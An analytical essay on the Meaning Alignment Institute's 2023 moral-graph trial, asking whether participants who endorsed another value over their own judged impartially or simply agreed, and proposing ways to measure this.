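# Endorsing another group's moral value over one's own: impartial judgement of wisdom or agreement?

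## Asking people which of two values is wiser

People sometimes rank another moral value above the one they started with. These rankings draw most attention when the higher-ranked value came from political opponents, because they seem to show that people can set aside their own commitments and judge which value is wiser. But those people may have agreed with the other value all along. The best-known results come from a 2023 trial with 500 Americans. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that studies how to align AI with human values, ran the trial with a grant from OpenAI.

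Each participant in the trial first picked one of three questions that somebody might put to ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from the parent of a ten-year-old who sat at his computer all day and refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The participant told a chatbot what ChatGPT should consider when answering the question, and the chatbot derived a value from their replies. The participant then read three short stories, each about a fictional person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. After each story, they judged whether that person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. The median participant took 15 minutes.

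Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. They designed it to give developers a target for training language models, but it relies on ordinary participants being able to tell a gain in wisdom from a change of taste.

### From a slogan to a values card

When asked for their values, many people offer a single word, such as "freedom", or a slogan. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value more narrowly, as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Their example is picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. Whether the place is open matters only as a means. Whether it allows for an intimate conversation matters in itself, because closeness is part of what the person wants to honour by meeting.

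GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, therefore kept steering people from opinions towards choices. It could ask them what good a rule is meant to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves, or what someone they admire would notice in the same position.

One transcript shows both how well this can work and where it goes wrong. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and life is sacred to God, which got the highest ideology rating of any reply to the abortion question. When the chatbot asked about a decision of her own, she recalled being frightened in college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. The interview ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their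 faith would violate hers. The card has no such limit, so the recorded value was already milder than the one she held.

A values card is a short written description of one value. It has a title, a one-sentence summary, and a list of what a person who holds the value attends to when choosing. The list matters most. Three people who all prize honesty would have three different cards if one attends to doubts about their own evidence, another to ways a listener could misread them, and the third to whether the words feel true as they speak them.

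Different interviews can also produce the same value, so the software compared each new card with existing ones. It treated two cards as the same value only if someone following either card's list would pay attention to exactly the same things. A participant whose value matched an existing card saw that card, whose wording came from someone else's interview, and told the researchers how well it fitted.

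The software also showed participants six of other people's cards, chosen for closeness to their own value, and they marked the ones they thought wise to apply to their chosen question. So some participants had already approved of a stranger's value without being told a story about someone adopting it.

### The transition story

A moral transition is a change from choosing by one value to choosing by another in a given situation. A transition story is about a fictional person who makes such a change. GPT-4 wrote these stories in stages. It first grouped cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For a pair of cards, it then described what both values were really about, what the change had clarified about the old value, and how each item on the old card's list carried over to the new one. Finally, it wrote the story that participants read alongside the two cards.

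Klingefjord and colleagues give one full example, from the parenting question. The card "Inspiring Discipline" lists role models and examples of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined actions bring. The card "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of real interest, and chances to guide people towards their passions. According to GPT-4's working, both values were about achievement and personal growth, and curiosity can drive these better than discipline alone. The narrator of the finished story used to believe in discipline, stuck to routines, followed role models, and often felt exhausted. Then a casual chat about astronomy led to hours of eager research without force, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

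The story is leading because it includes nobody who is disciplined and content, and it leaves out the boy who won't do his homework. This is partly deliberate. The researchers wrote their prompts to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, because they wanted participants to assess a claimed gain rather than pick a favourite. They concede that GPT-4's own biases may enter the stories, and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people.

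The software chose each participant's three stories by how close their themes were to the participant's own card, so the character in a story did not necessarily start from the participant's value. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published in August 2023 before the trial, described a more direct original plan, in which participants would decide whether some other value was more comprehensive than the one they had just articulated. In the trial, they judged a fictional person's change of value instead.

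When a majority of participants judged that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with a context, in this case situations where motivation is an issue. They also wanted little disagreement about the arrow's direction, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial. Together, the arrows form a map of values called the moral graph.

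### What "wiser" means

Participants answered a question that used the everyday word "wiser", which Klingefjord and colleagues define technically. Value B is wiser than value A in a context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there. This is a stronger relation than being better, because someone may think kindness is a better value than punctuality and still need both.

Value B can make value A unnecessary by clarifying what was important in A. Curiosity supposedly does this for discipline. If a parent wanted discipline because it gives a child a sense of achievement, and curiosity does that more effectively, then a parent who learns to spark curiosity loses nothing they cared about. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor.

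B can also make A unnecessary by balancing it with other values, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose authors include all three creators of the procedure, gives the example of honesty and tact, which conflict and neither of which contains the other. Someone who has learned to choose between them based on respect for the listener knows when each should come first, and no longer has to weigh one against the other.

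Many changes fit neither description. The parenting question also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moves from curiosity to that value has decided that a different good matters, without learning anything new about what curiosity was for. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus and report that participants saw neither value as better.

But the line between a gain and a shift depends on what the old value was for. Suppose a parent wants discipline because much of life is dull work that somebody has to do whether or not it interests them. For that parent, curiosity leaves out the good that discipline served, so moving from discipline to curiosity is as much a shift in focus as moving from curiosity to family life. The story hides this possibility because GPT-4's output had already fixed what both values were really about.

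The definition also refers to a person's judgement. Klingefjord and colleagues define what it is for someone to *consider* one value wiser than another in a context, so that they can discuss moral learning without first settling on an ultimate standard such as a universal rule or the maximisation of pleasure. Their definition leaves open whether there is any further fact about which value is wiser that a judge could get right or wrong.

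### Why ask for wisdom and not for votes

Klingefjord and colleagues have two objections to voting on values and averaging them, although voting would be much simpler. First, they argue that different contexts call for different values. A single person in a city may need different values from someone with a family of 12 in a small town, and an average loses the information about which value is useful where. Second, they argue that people's values improve as they face new situations and see what they had overlooked. Averaging would ignore this learning, which in their words means "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

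The method of ranking values in the graph also depends on whether people are judging wisdom or only agreement. Suppose Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's wiser than hers. In its 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggested that Alice could count as a supporter of Carla's value, even though she never considered it, because she has in effect called Betty wise about this. The trial's researchers got a similar effect with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. But counting Alice's support this way makes sense only if she recognised some insight of Betty's, because merely liking Betty's value is no reason to trust Betty's judgement of Carla's.

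Much therefore depends on whether participants answer the question they are asked. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted everyone to look for the wisest response, rather than the one they preferred or the one that would give their group power. In its trial report, the institute stresses that participants were asked whether the character became wiser and did not have to state which value they liked more. It took a yes as a proxy for the judgement that the new value is more comprehensive. The wording is reasonable, but it cannot by itself settle whether people answered that question or the easier one of which value they liked. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the stories make their intended reading more likely without guaranteeing it.

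Edelman and colleagues make a more general case for this approach. They argue that a preference ordering shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. Two groups that disagree about free speech and content moderation then seem to differ only in taste, although each has reasons that the other could answer. Likewise, the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like any other change of preference. They want representations of value in which a change counts as an improvement only if there is a reason it is better, for instance that the new value repairs an error or omission in the old one. They cite Moral Graph Elicitation as an example, and describe its participants as reasoning about how their values "fit together".

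That description is generous, because in the step that produced the arrows, participants only answered yes, no or "not sure", and GPT-4 had already written the reasons into the story. One parent may have realised while reading that curiosity serves what they had always wanted from discipline, and another may have favoured curiosity for years, but both add the same yes to the arrow.

### From the verdict to the judge

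To tell these two parents apart, one would look for an endorsement against one's own value: a judge's verdict that a transition away from a value the judge holds is a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues lean on verdicts of roughly this kind. They report that most participants endorsed the wiser-ranked value ahead of their own, and they infer that a weaker judge can evaluate the moral reasoning of a stronger one. They do not lay the inference out step by step. To get from such a verdict to a conclusion about the judge, it needs four premises:

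1. The value given up was the judge's own.
2. The value endorsed was not already the judge's.
3. A judge who merely agreed would have favoured their own value.
4. Nothing else explains the verdict.

Therefore the judge was impartial and recognised wisdom. In this argument, a judgement is impartial if it would have been the same had the judge held the other value.

Suppose a parent ends the interview with the discipline card and then answers yes to the astronomy story. Premise 1 requires that the parent really chooses by discipline and that the card describes how. Premise 2 is false if the parent also valued curiosity, as many parents do. The yes counts as evidence because of premise 3, which assumes that plain agreement would have led the parent to favour discipline. Premise 4 has to rule out every other explanation for the yes, and an obvious one is that the story makes discipline exhausting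 and curiosity fun.

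## Agreeing, being impartial and recognising wisdom

The argument from an endorsement to the judge reaches two conclusions at once: that the judge was impartial and that the judge recognised wisdom. It sets both against the possibility that the judge only agreed. But agreement, impartiality and wisdom are not rival answers to one question. They are separate properties of a verdict, and a verdict can have any of them without the other two:

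- A verdict expresses agreement if it follows from values the judge already had.
- A verdict is impartial between A and B if the judge would have reached it while holding either value.
- A verdict is correct if the value it favours really is the wiser one in that context.

Suppose that curiosity really is wiser than discipline for the boy who won't do his homework. A mother who has prized curiosity for years says yes to the astronomy story at once. Her verdict is correct and expresses agreement, but it isn't impartial, because she would have said no if she had spent those years prizing discipline. A father who wants to finish the survey clicks yes on every story. His verdict is impartial, because he would have clicked yes whichever value he prized, and it is correct by luck. Another father prizes discipline but says yes because he likes to think of himself as open-minded. If he had prized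 curiosity, the same wish would have led him to find merit in discipline. His verdict is correct, although he neither agreed nor judged impartially.

People can also agree and be impartial at the same time. If the parents with a discipline card valued curiosity all along, as the parents with a curiosity card did, then everyone says yes because of values they already had, and nobody's answer depends on their card.

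### What impartiality asks of a judge

In the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if their conduct in that respect doesn't depend on which members gain or lose. A professor can be impartial between job candidates and still prefer her own children to other people's. When someone judges values, the group is the people who hold A and the people who hold B, and the respect is the answer to the question about wisdom. A judge may therefore be impartial between strict and easy-going parents but partial between Democrats and Republicans.

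An impartial judge doesn't have to find A and B equally wise. The professor is impartial between candidates if she chooses on merit, and she will usually prefer one of them strongly. An impartial judge can also judge badly. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a parent who has already promised an heirloom to one of two sons tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. The toss is impartial but wrong, because it ignores the promise.

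Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) gives the classic account of how a partial person can judge impartially. Smith noticed that an immense landscape seemed only to fill the little window he wrote by. He could compare the landscape with his room only by imagining himself at an equal distance from both. In the same way, he argued, we overrate our own interests against another person's until we look at both "neither with our own eyes nor yet with his", but as a third person with no particular connection to either side. Smith called this imagined judge the impartial spectator.

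Smith's method suggests that people can test their own judgement by swapping places with someone else. He held that we judge our own conduct by viewing it from another man's situation, "with his eyes and from his station". A parent who values discipline can ask whether the move to curiosity would look like a gain to a parent who had always lived by curiosity. If the first parent imagines running the other household but keeps their own outlook, they will probably still miss the discipline. Impartial judgement, as defined here, requires a deeper swap, in which the parent imagines holding the other value. That is closer to what Smith wrote about sympathy, in which we become "in some measure the same person" as the one we feel for.

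Impartiality is harder when people disagree about values than when their interests conflict. Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence can put their interests aside and judge by their sense of fairness. In a dispute about values, a judge who puts both values aside needs something else to judge by. In the trial, that was the shared good that GPT-4 named for each pair of values. People who hold A and people who hold B can reach the same verdict by that standard, provided that each side accepts GPT-4's account of what its own value was for.

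Smith thought that the impartial spectator was never further away than among political opponents, or "contending parties", and he called faction and fanaticism by far the greatest corrupters of moral sentiments. According to *The Partially Impartial Spectator* (2023), psychological research has shown that trying to be impartial often reinforces both prejudice against others and bias in one's own favour. So experimenters can't assume that people asked to judge impartially will do so, and have to measure whether they did.

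### The own-side gap

Experimenters cannot assign participants a different moral value, but they can compare people who already hold different ones. The own-side gap is the share of B-holders who call the move from A to B wiser, minus the share of A-holders who do. If the two groups are otherwise alike, each group's verdicts show how the other would have judged if their values were swapped. In that case, a large positive gap means that verdicts depend heavily on which value a participant holds. A negative gap would mean that people favour the value they don't hold, which is no more impartial than favouring their own.

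The table shows three invented results for one transition from A to B, with 100 people in each group. The last column shows how many people in 100 could have reached the same verdict whichever value they held, again assuming the groups are otherwise alike.

| Invented case | B-holders who say "wiser" | A-holders who say "wiser" | Own-side gap | "Wiser" in the whole sample | Same verdict with either value |
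|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal groups | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 60% | 20 to 50 |
| Even-handed groups | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 61% | 22 to 98 |
| Shared blind spot | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% | 80 to 100 |

In the loyal groups, 35 of the 100 people who hold A endorse B against their own value, compared with 85% of those who hold B. If the A-holders had held B, another 50 of them would have endorsed it, so at least half of the judges gave a verdict that depended on which value they happened to hold. The gap need not be bias, since people who live by B may have learned something that A-holders haven't, but it is far from impartiality. The 35 who endorsed B may each have judged impartially, but their endorsements don't show that people in general do, because this many people can endorse another group's value even when their own group is strongly partial.

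The whole-sample figures don't show this. The share saying yes is 60% in the loyal groups and 61% in the even-handed ones, so both get an arrow under the trial's majority rule. If the researchers recruited three A-holders for every B-holder, only 47.5% of the loyal sample would say yes and the arrow would disappear, but the even-handed sample would still give a majority of more than 60%. So where the gap between A-holders and B-holders is wide, the arrow partly depends on who took part.

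A small gap doesn't guarantee that each person judged impartially. In the even-handed groups, 40 people in 100 might say yes only if B were their own value, and 38 only if it were not. The gap would be only 2 points, although 78 people's verdicts would depend on what they held. Such a population would be odd, and carelessness is a likelier problem, because people who click at random or always say yes also produce a gap near zero. Experimenters can check for this by showing some participants the reverse story, in which the character moves from B to A. Attentive judges who think B wiser will mostly reject that move, while people who always say yes will accept it.

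The last row of the table contains the best evidence of impartiality. At most 10 people in 100 say no when they hold A, and at most 10 when they hold B, so at least 80 must say yes whichever value they hold, though they may still be wrong.

### From impartial to wise

Smith's discussion of custom shows how this can happen. His example was the killing of newborn infants in ancient Greece, and he concluded that if custom could sanction that, there is scarcely any practice "so gross which it cannot authorize".

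Suppose the survey were run in a city with that custom. Some fathers raise every child born to them because they believe that many children bring a family luck, while others raise only as many as the estate can support. In the transition story, a father gives up the superstition and learns to plan, and 90% of each group say that he has become wiser. The own-side gap is zero, and no father is favouring his own side. Yet the change kills infants whom the superstition had protected, and neither value directs a father's attention to the child.

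Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of "wiser" would not reveal the mistake, because it depends only on whether a person still needs the old value, and the father who plans doesn't miss his superstition. Calling the verdict wrong requires a standard that nobody in the survey is applying.

Philosophers have imagined an ideal observer, a judge whose verdicts settle what is right. In the versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the observer is impartial and usually also knows every relevant non-moral fact and makes no errors of reasoning. Some critics object that a judge without emotions or personal interests would be a poor guide to morality, and a defender can respond by adding compassion, and then practical wisdom. But people who are not wise have no idea what a very wise observer would choose. The definition also becomes circular, since the observer is ideal because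 she makes proper judgements, which are defined as the ones she makes.

The moral graph runs the same risk. If a value counts as wise because participants endorse it, the wisdom of the endorsed values cannot be evidence that participants recognise wisdom. Showing that impartial verdicts are also wise requires evidence about the values that does not come from those verdicts.

The economist Amartya Sen argued for open impartiality, which brings outsiders into a society's deliberations. He credited the idea to Adam Smith, although the two had different things in mind. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) explain in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* that Smith's spectator is an imagined figure whom individuals consult about their own conduct, while Sen's spectators are real observers who take part in public discussion and whose views can shift the society's shared beliefs.

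That difference matters when a community shares a blind spot. *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) argues that the imagined spectator can't cure parochialism, because it is formed by socialisation and passes on conventional norms. A bystander with no stake has the same problem. AdamSmithWorks, in *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS*, describes such a person as a representative member of the population, biases included. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, is more hopeful. He argues that people's consciences form through contact with others, including outsiders, so people can revise judgements that their own community got wrong.

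The own-side gap is a closed test in Sen's sense, because it compares only people who hold A with people who hold B. In the trial, both groups came from a single country. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how well their procedure would work in very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They add that the moral graph may do poorly in contexts "where no humans have become wise".

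Putting the Greek survey to foreigners who customarily raise every child would help, but their disagreement would not settle the matter, because someone would still have to decide whether they had noticed an error or merely had a different custom. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, finds Sen ambivalent here between essentialism and cultural relativism. In the Greek case, the foreigners can give a reason, that the infant's life matters, which the fathers would have to answer. That reason would carry much more weight than a count of how many outsiders disagree.

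### What an experiment has to record

To detect agreement, experimenters need to know who holds which value before anyone reads a story, since a good story may change what people believe they valued all along. One values card per participant doesn't give them enough information. It would be better to ask everyone about both A and B at the start, and to sort them into those who hold only A, only B, both or neither. If someone who already held both endorses the other group's value, they are probably agreeing with it, but without the initial questions experimenters could mistake this for an endorsement against the person's own value.

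People who hold neither value are also useful, because they come closest to Smith's third person. They can help show which side is the outlier, which the gap alone can't. If 80% of them called the change wiser, the A-holders in the loyal groups would be the outliers, and if only 40% did, the B-holders would be. Konow (2009), in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, proposes a general method for measuring impartial views about fairness empirically, and notes that most theories of justice associate impartiality with limited information and with consensus. The example of the Greek fathers is a reason not to rely too heavily on consensus.

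To measure the gap, experimenters need each group's votes on the same transition, presented through the same story. They should also count "no" and "not sure" separately, because if 35% of those who hold A say yes, it matters whether the other 65% reject the change or can't decide.

They need many votes on each transition too. The trial collected at most 1,500 verdicts, and the finished graph had 100 arrows, so each arrow received at most 15 verdicts on average. Only some of those 15 judges would have held either of the two values. Even with 100 holders of each value, the margin of error around a gap of 2 points would be more than 13 points either way. An experiment on impartiality would work better if it showed everyone the same few transitions.

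Even a precise gap compares different people. Those who hold A may be older or more religious than those who hold B, and the difference in votes may come from that. Random assignment removes the problem, and experimenters can randomly assign two things:

- *The source label*, meaning information about which person or party a value came from. Half of the participants might read that value B came from Democrats and half that it came from Republicans. If the verdict changes with the label, participants are responding to who holds the value.
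- *Ownership.* Half might read that a card came from their own interview and half that it came from a stranger's. Nobody would have to lie if the experimenters used matched cards like the trial's, because both descriptions of those are partly true.

Neither switch changes what the judge values. A mother who has always valued curiosity will call it wiser under any label. If a verdict stays the same after both switches, we can rule out loyalty to a party and attachment to whatever counts as "mine", but the judge may still simply agree with the value. So experimenters need the judge's prior values and the group votes as well as the switches.

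None of these records is evidence of whether the verdict is correct. To find out, experimenters would have to look at what happens to people who really make the transition. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transition stories from users' chats might one day replace the generated ones, which would at least give experimenters real people to follow. Going by the trial's definition, they could check whether parents who have learned to choose by curiosity still find that they need discipline a year later. The Greek father would pass this check, however, because he never goes back to his superstition. Experimenters would therefore also have to record how the change affected people, starting with his children.

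## What the trial with 500 Americans found across party lines

Two results from the 2023 trial make its participants look impartial. That October, the Meaning Alignment Institute reported many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and then agreed that a third was wiser. The following year, Klingefjord and colleagues reported that 89% of people whose value the graph ranked as less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. Both results are weaker than they sound, partly because of what the researchers counted and partly because of what they didn't publish.

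### Who took part

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies. They tried the procedure on 50 people first, because they doubted that participants could manage such a demanding task, and then ran it with 500. They describe the 500 as representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, but a case study advertising Prolific's services (Prolific, 2024) describes a sampling tool that balances sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers are more likely to be right about their own sample, but neither account gives the number of Republicans and Democrats, which is needed to support a claim about the two parties.

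The participants may also have been more favourable to the project than the public is. OpenAI funded this team and nine others. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), some of the teams found that the people they recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. OpenAI doesn't name those teams, so the finding may not apply to this trial.

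Participants chose one of three questions, so the people who judged stories about abortion had preferred that topic to homework or the Capitol riot. Klingefjord and colleagues call all three questions divisive, but they don't report how many people chose each. The homework question doesn't obviously divide the parties, and the transition the researchers explain in most detail, from discipline to curiosity, comes from that question.

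The interview produced a values card for 97% of participants. After the software merged duplicates, there were 85 values and 100 arrows between them.

Prolific describes the last task differently. It says participants decided whether another response was more comprehensive than the one they had written, so every verdict would have been for or against their own value. That matches the institute's plan from before the trial. But the researchers' two reports on the trial are the better source, and both describe verdicts on a fictional character. Some participants probably read about a character giving up a value they held themselves, since the software matched the three stories to their card, but neither report gives the number.

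### How verdicts became arrows

The researchers published two different rules for turning verdicts into arrows.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | A gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated or parallel concern, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for an arrow | Little disagreement about direction, and answers not widely spread | A majority says the new value is wiser |
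| Dropped as contested | 2 of 71 candidates | About 4% |
| Arrows left | 69, by subtraction | 100 |

The institute's rule is stricter. The researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread over the options. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits when people split evenly over four answers.

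Suppose 15 people judge a transition, and 8 call it a gain in wisdom while 7 call it a loss. The entropy is almost 1 bit, compared with about 0.35 bits for a split of 14 to 1. The institute doesn't state its entropy cut-off in the report, but a split of 8 to 7 would fail the test of direction anyway. Under the majority rule in the later paper, the same 8 votes are enough for an arrow. This looser rule may explain why one report of the trial has 69 arrows and the other has 100, although the researchers don't discuss the difference.

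The finished graph shows agreement because the researchers removed the pairs on which people disagreed. The agreement among the remaining arrows is therefore no evidence that people agree about values.

The small number of removals is better evidence, since participants could have disagreed about many more than 2 of the 71 candidates. But GPT-4 had already chosen those candidates, which make up about 2% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values. Many of the other pairs combine unrelated values. GPT-4 proposed only changes that could plausibly be gains in wisdom, so the candidates were the transitions participants were least likely to dispute.

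The graph could also have few disputes because participants tend to say yes whatever the story. Suppose they do so 70% of the time and each candidate arrow has 15 voters, the most that the trial's size allows on average. About 5% of the candidates would then fall short of a majority by chance, close to the 4% that Klingefjord and colleagues report. The graph would have hardly any disputes even though nobody distinguished one transition from another.

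This is only an illustration, because neither report gives the overall share of yes answers. The institute released data on the participants and their contributions, which may be enough to work it out. The real participants didn't approve of everything. On the screen that showed them other people's cards, they ticked only about 38% of those they saw. However, a card only describes a value, whereas a transition story is an argument for one.

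Klingefjord and colleagues also point to the graph's coherence. It contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead from a value through others and back to itself, and they ignored that cycle's arrows when they ranked the values. But a graph with 100 arrows among 85 values would have few cycles even if the arrows pointed at random. If each arrow joins a different pair, 84 are enough to connect all the values, and each of the remaining 16 closes a loop. A loop is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way round. With random directions, that would be true of about four of the 16 loops if each had three values, and about two if each had four. One cycle is therefore only slightly better than chance. The order may also come more from GPT-4 than from the participants, because people who say yes to most stories will reproduce whatever order the stories suggest.

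### One Republican, one Democrat and a third value

In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute described "many instances" in which Republicans and Democrats voted for different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. According to a footnote, the researchers checked this by searching their data for cases where a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and each judged a third value, C, wiser than the one they had voted for.

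Such a case doesn't show anybody endorsing an opponent's value. The Republican compared A with C, the Democrat compared B with C, and neither had to consider the other's starting value. C might have come from a Republican's interview, a Democrat's or an independent's. At most, the search found people from both parties who judged the same value wiser than the one they started with. That is interesting, but it's a weaker finding than a Democrat calling a Republican's value wiser than their own.

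It isn't clear that A and B were the two people's own values either. Participants voted for values by ticking other people's cards, and the footnote refers to a value that someone "voted for", not one drawn out in their interview. If the footnote counts those ticks as votes, the Republican in the example may only have thought A was a sensible thing for ChatGPT to consider.

The institute links to the query and its results, but in the report itself it doesn't give the number of cases or break down any arrow by party. It also doesn't estimate how many cases would turn up if party made no difference, or if people weren't judging the stories at all.

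The baseline matters because a Republican and a Democrat can agree by chance. If everyone says "wiser" 70% of the time, a random Republican and a random Democrat will both say it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, the same rate as two random Democrats.

If participants answered by tossing a coin, both members of a pair would say "wiser" a quarter of the time. With 10 separate pairs judging stories that end in the same value C, the chance that at least one pair would agree in this way would be 94%. Finding one such pair for a value is therefore little evidence of real agreement. With 500 participants giving three verdicts each, there could be many such pairs by chance alone.

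Pairs are also a poor way to detect a difference between the parties. Suppose Republicans call a set of transitions wiser 80% of the time and Democrats 60%. Both members of a mixed pair would then say yes in 48% of cases, one point less than if both parties had said yes 70% of the time. Comparing mixed pairs with same-party pairs hardly helps, because two Republicans would both say yes in 64% of cases and two Democrats in 36%, which averages 50%. A 20-point gap between the parties becomes a 2-point gap between the two kinds of pair. The gap between the parties would be obvious if the researchers had reported each party's yes votes on each arrow.

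Another team in the same grant programme came closer to doing this. OpenAI reports that the policy guidelines the Collective Dialogues team drew up with American participants, including one on vaccine information, all had more than 72% support across Democrats, independents and Republicans. That team also designed its procedure to find proposals that would be popular with every group, so the agreement reflects that design. Still, the figure holds across all three groups, so the support did not come from one party alone.

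The moral graph offers no such assurance. The institute calls it a "bridging result", a term for methods that favour proposals with support from people who usually disagree, but the researchers didn't consider party when they drew its arrows. Suppose 5 Democrats, 5 independents and 5 Republicans vote on an arrow. If all 5 Democrats and 3 independents say yes, the arrow passes under the majority rule with no Republican support, though the institute's stricter rule would probably reject it.

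Klingefjord and colleagues left the search out of their paper on the trial. They mention finding convergence "across the political spectrum" in a passage on the limits of a purely American sample, but they don't report any verdicts by party.

### What the parties agreed about

Participants judged how a chatbot should behave. In the case of the Christian girl, the question was what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and the institute says Republicans and Democrats agreed on this "despite having different views about abortion itself".

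In the trial's examples, neither side had to give up much to agree. Participants agreed that it is better to help someone who is confused about a choice engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They also thought a chatbot should do more than list different viewpoints. Helping people find mentors or explore their options was better, and helping them think critically about each perspective was better still. A Republican who believes that abortion is murder and a Democrat who believes that it is nobody else's business can both accept all of this, just as opposing lawyers can agree on how a judge should run the courtroom while each still wants to win.

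So even a perfect cross-party result here would be about the ethics of giving advice. It might usefully show that the parties agree on that more than people expect, but it wouldn't show that someone can recognise wisdom in an opponent's view of abortion.

The procedure also avoids the disputes in which impartiality would be hardest. In its plan of August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute said it had designed several stages to filter out questions about who should win and who should lose. The interview was meant to draw out values instead of a group's goals, and the request for "wise" suggestions was meant to discourage people from choosing what served their own side. The institute added that the final stage assumes people can find, and agree on, a balance of values in which everybody wins. It's reasonable to leave power struggles out of a procedure that can't settle them, but a trial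 based on that assumption provides little evidence that people will find such a balance when their own side stands to lose.

The October report nevertheless says it has shown that people "put aside their ideological affiliations and self-interested positions". The task required little of this, because participants had nothing to gain or lose from the verdict on a fictional parent or on ChatGPT's manner. The institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

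The cards and stories didn't carry source labels either, so participants didn't know which party a value came from. This kept them from rejecting a value simply for being Democratic, or endorsing one as a gesture of goodwill towards the other side. But it also meant the trial didn't test how people judge a value they know to be their opponents'.

The missing labels also cast doubt on one of the institute's best-known figures. The institute reports in its summary that 75% of participants "gained substantial respect for those across the political divide". But further down, both it and Klingefjord and colleagues describe the survey question as being about respect for other participants after seeing their values. A Republican who liked a card could not tell whether it came from a Democrat.

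Some of the agreement may have arisen because the cards were too general for the two parties to disagree about. Participants ticked the cards that seemed wise for their question, choosing from cards that other people had written for that question and for the other two. They ticked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards were so general that the question hardly mattered, and a card about homework suited a question about abortion just as well. The software also favoured cards close to each person's own, which would narrow the difference.

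### Two accounts of the 89%

The 89% looks like stronger evidence, because it seems to concern people's own values directly. But Klingefjord and colleagues give two accounts of it.

According to the paper's main text, participants saw their own value and two of its neighbours in the final graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% agreed. According to an appendix, people who had articulated a "less wise value" were asked whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and 89% did.

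These are different questions. A participant may accept a place in the middle of the graph because that is how the votes fell, or because they like seeing another value ranked below their own, and still believe that their own value is better. The two accounts also describe different groups, since the main text refers to participants in general and the appendix only to those whose value others had judged less wise. It would be a coincidence if both groups and both questions produced the same percentage.

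The appendix refers back to the main text for its figure, and the only matching question there is about fairness. In the abstract, the researchers also say that 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. So the appendix probably restates this result loosely, and the 89% is the share of people who thought their place in the graph was fair.

Two of the paper's larger conclusions depend on the stronger reading. The first is that a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger one's moral reasoning, which the researchers infer partly from participants having endorsed values that others considered wiser than theirs. The second is that the ranking method can count indirect support, such as Alice's for Carla's value. The researchers concede that this rests on an assumption, and cite the same survey results as a sign that it holds for at least one step. The 89%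 supports neither conclusion if people were only saying that their position was fair.

Even if the appendix is right that participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, they did so after learning that other people had judged it wiser, and a group's verdict can change moral judgements by itself. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 2,159 people and 135 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault in a personal conflict.

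Each participant read two dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed and disagreed with them, without the users' reasons, while a control group did an unrelated task about the dilemma's topic. Then everyone answered again. A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgements in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw how the forum had split. Participants were more likely to weaken their judgement when more forum users disagreed with them.

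An effect of that size couldn't by itself produce an 89% endorsement rate. About five in six judgements didn't weaken after people saw the split, and many of those that did may have lost only some confidence. But the 15.9% average includes people who learned that the forum agreed with them. The people in the trial's appendix had all learned that others preferred a different value, so the average probably understates the pressure on them. However, people may hold their own values more firmly than their opinions about a stranger's quarrel.

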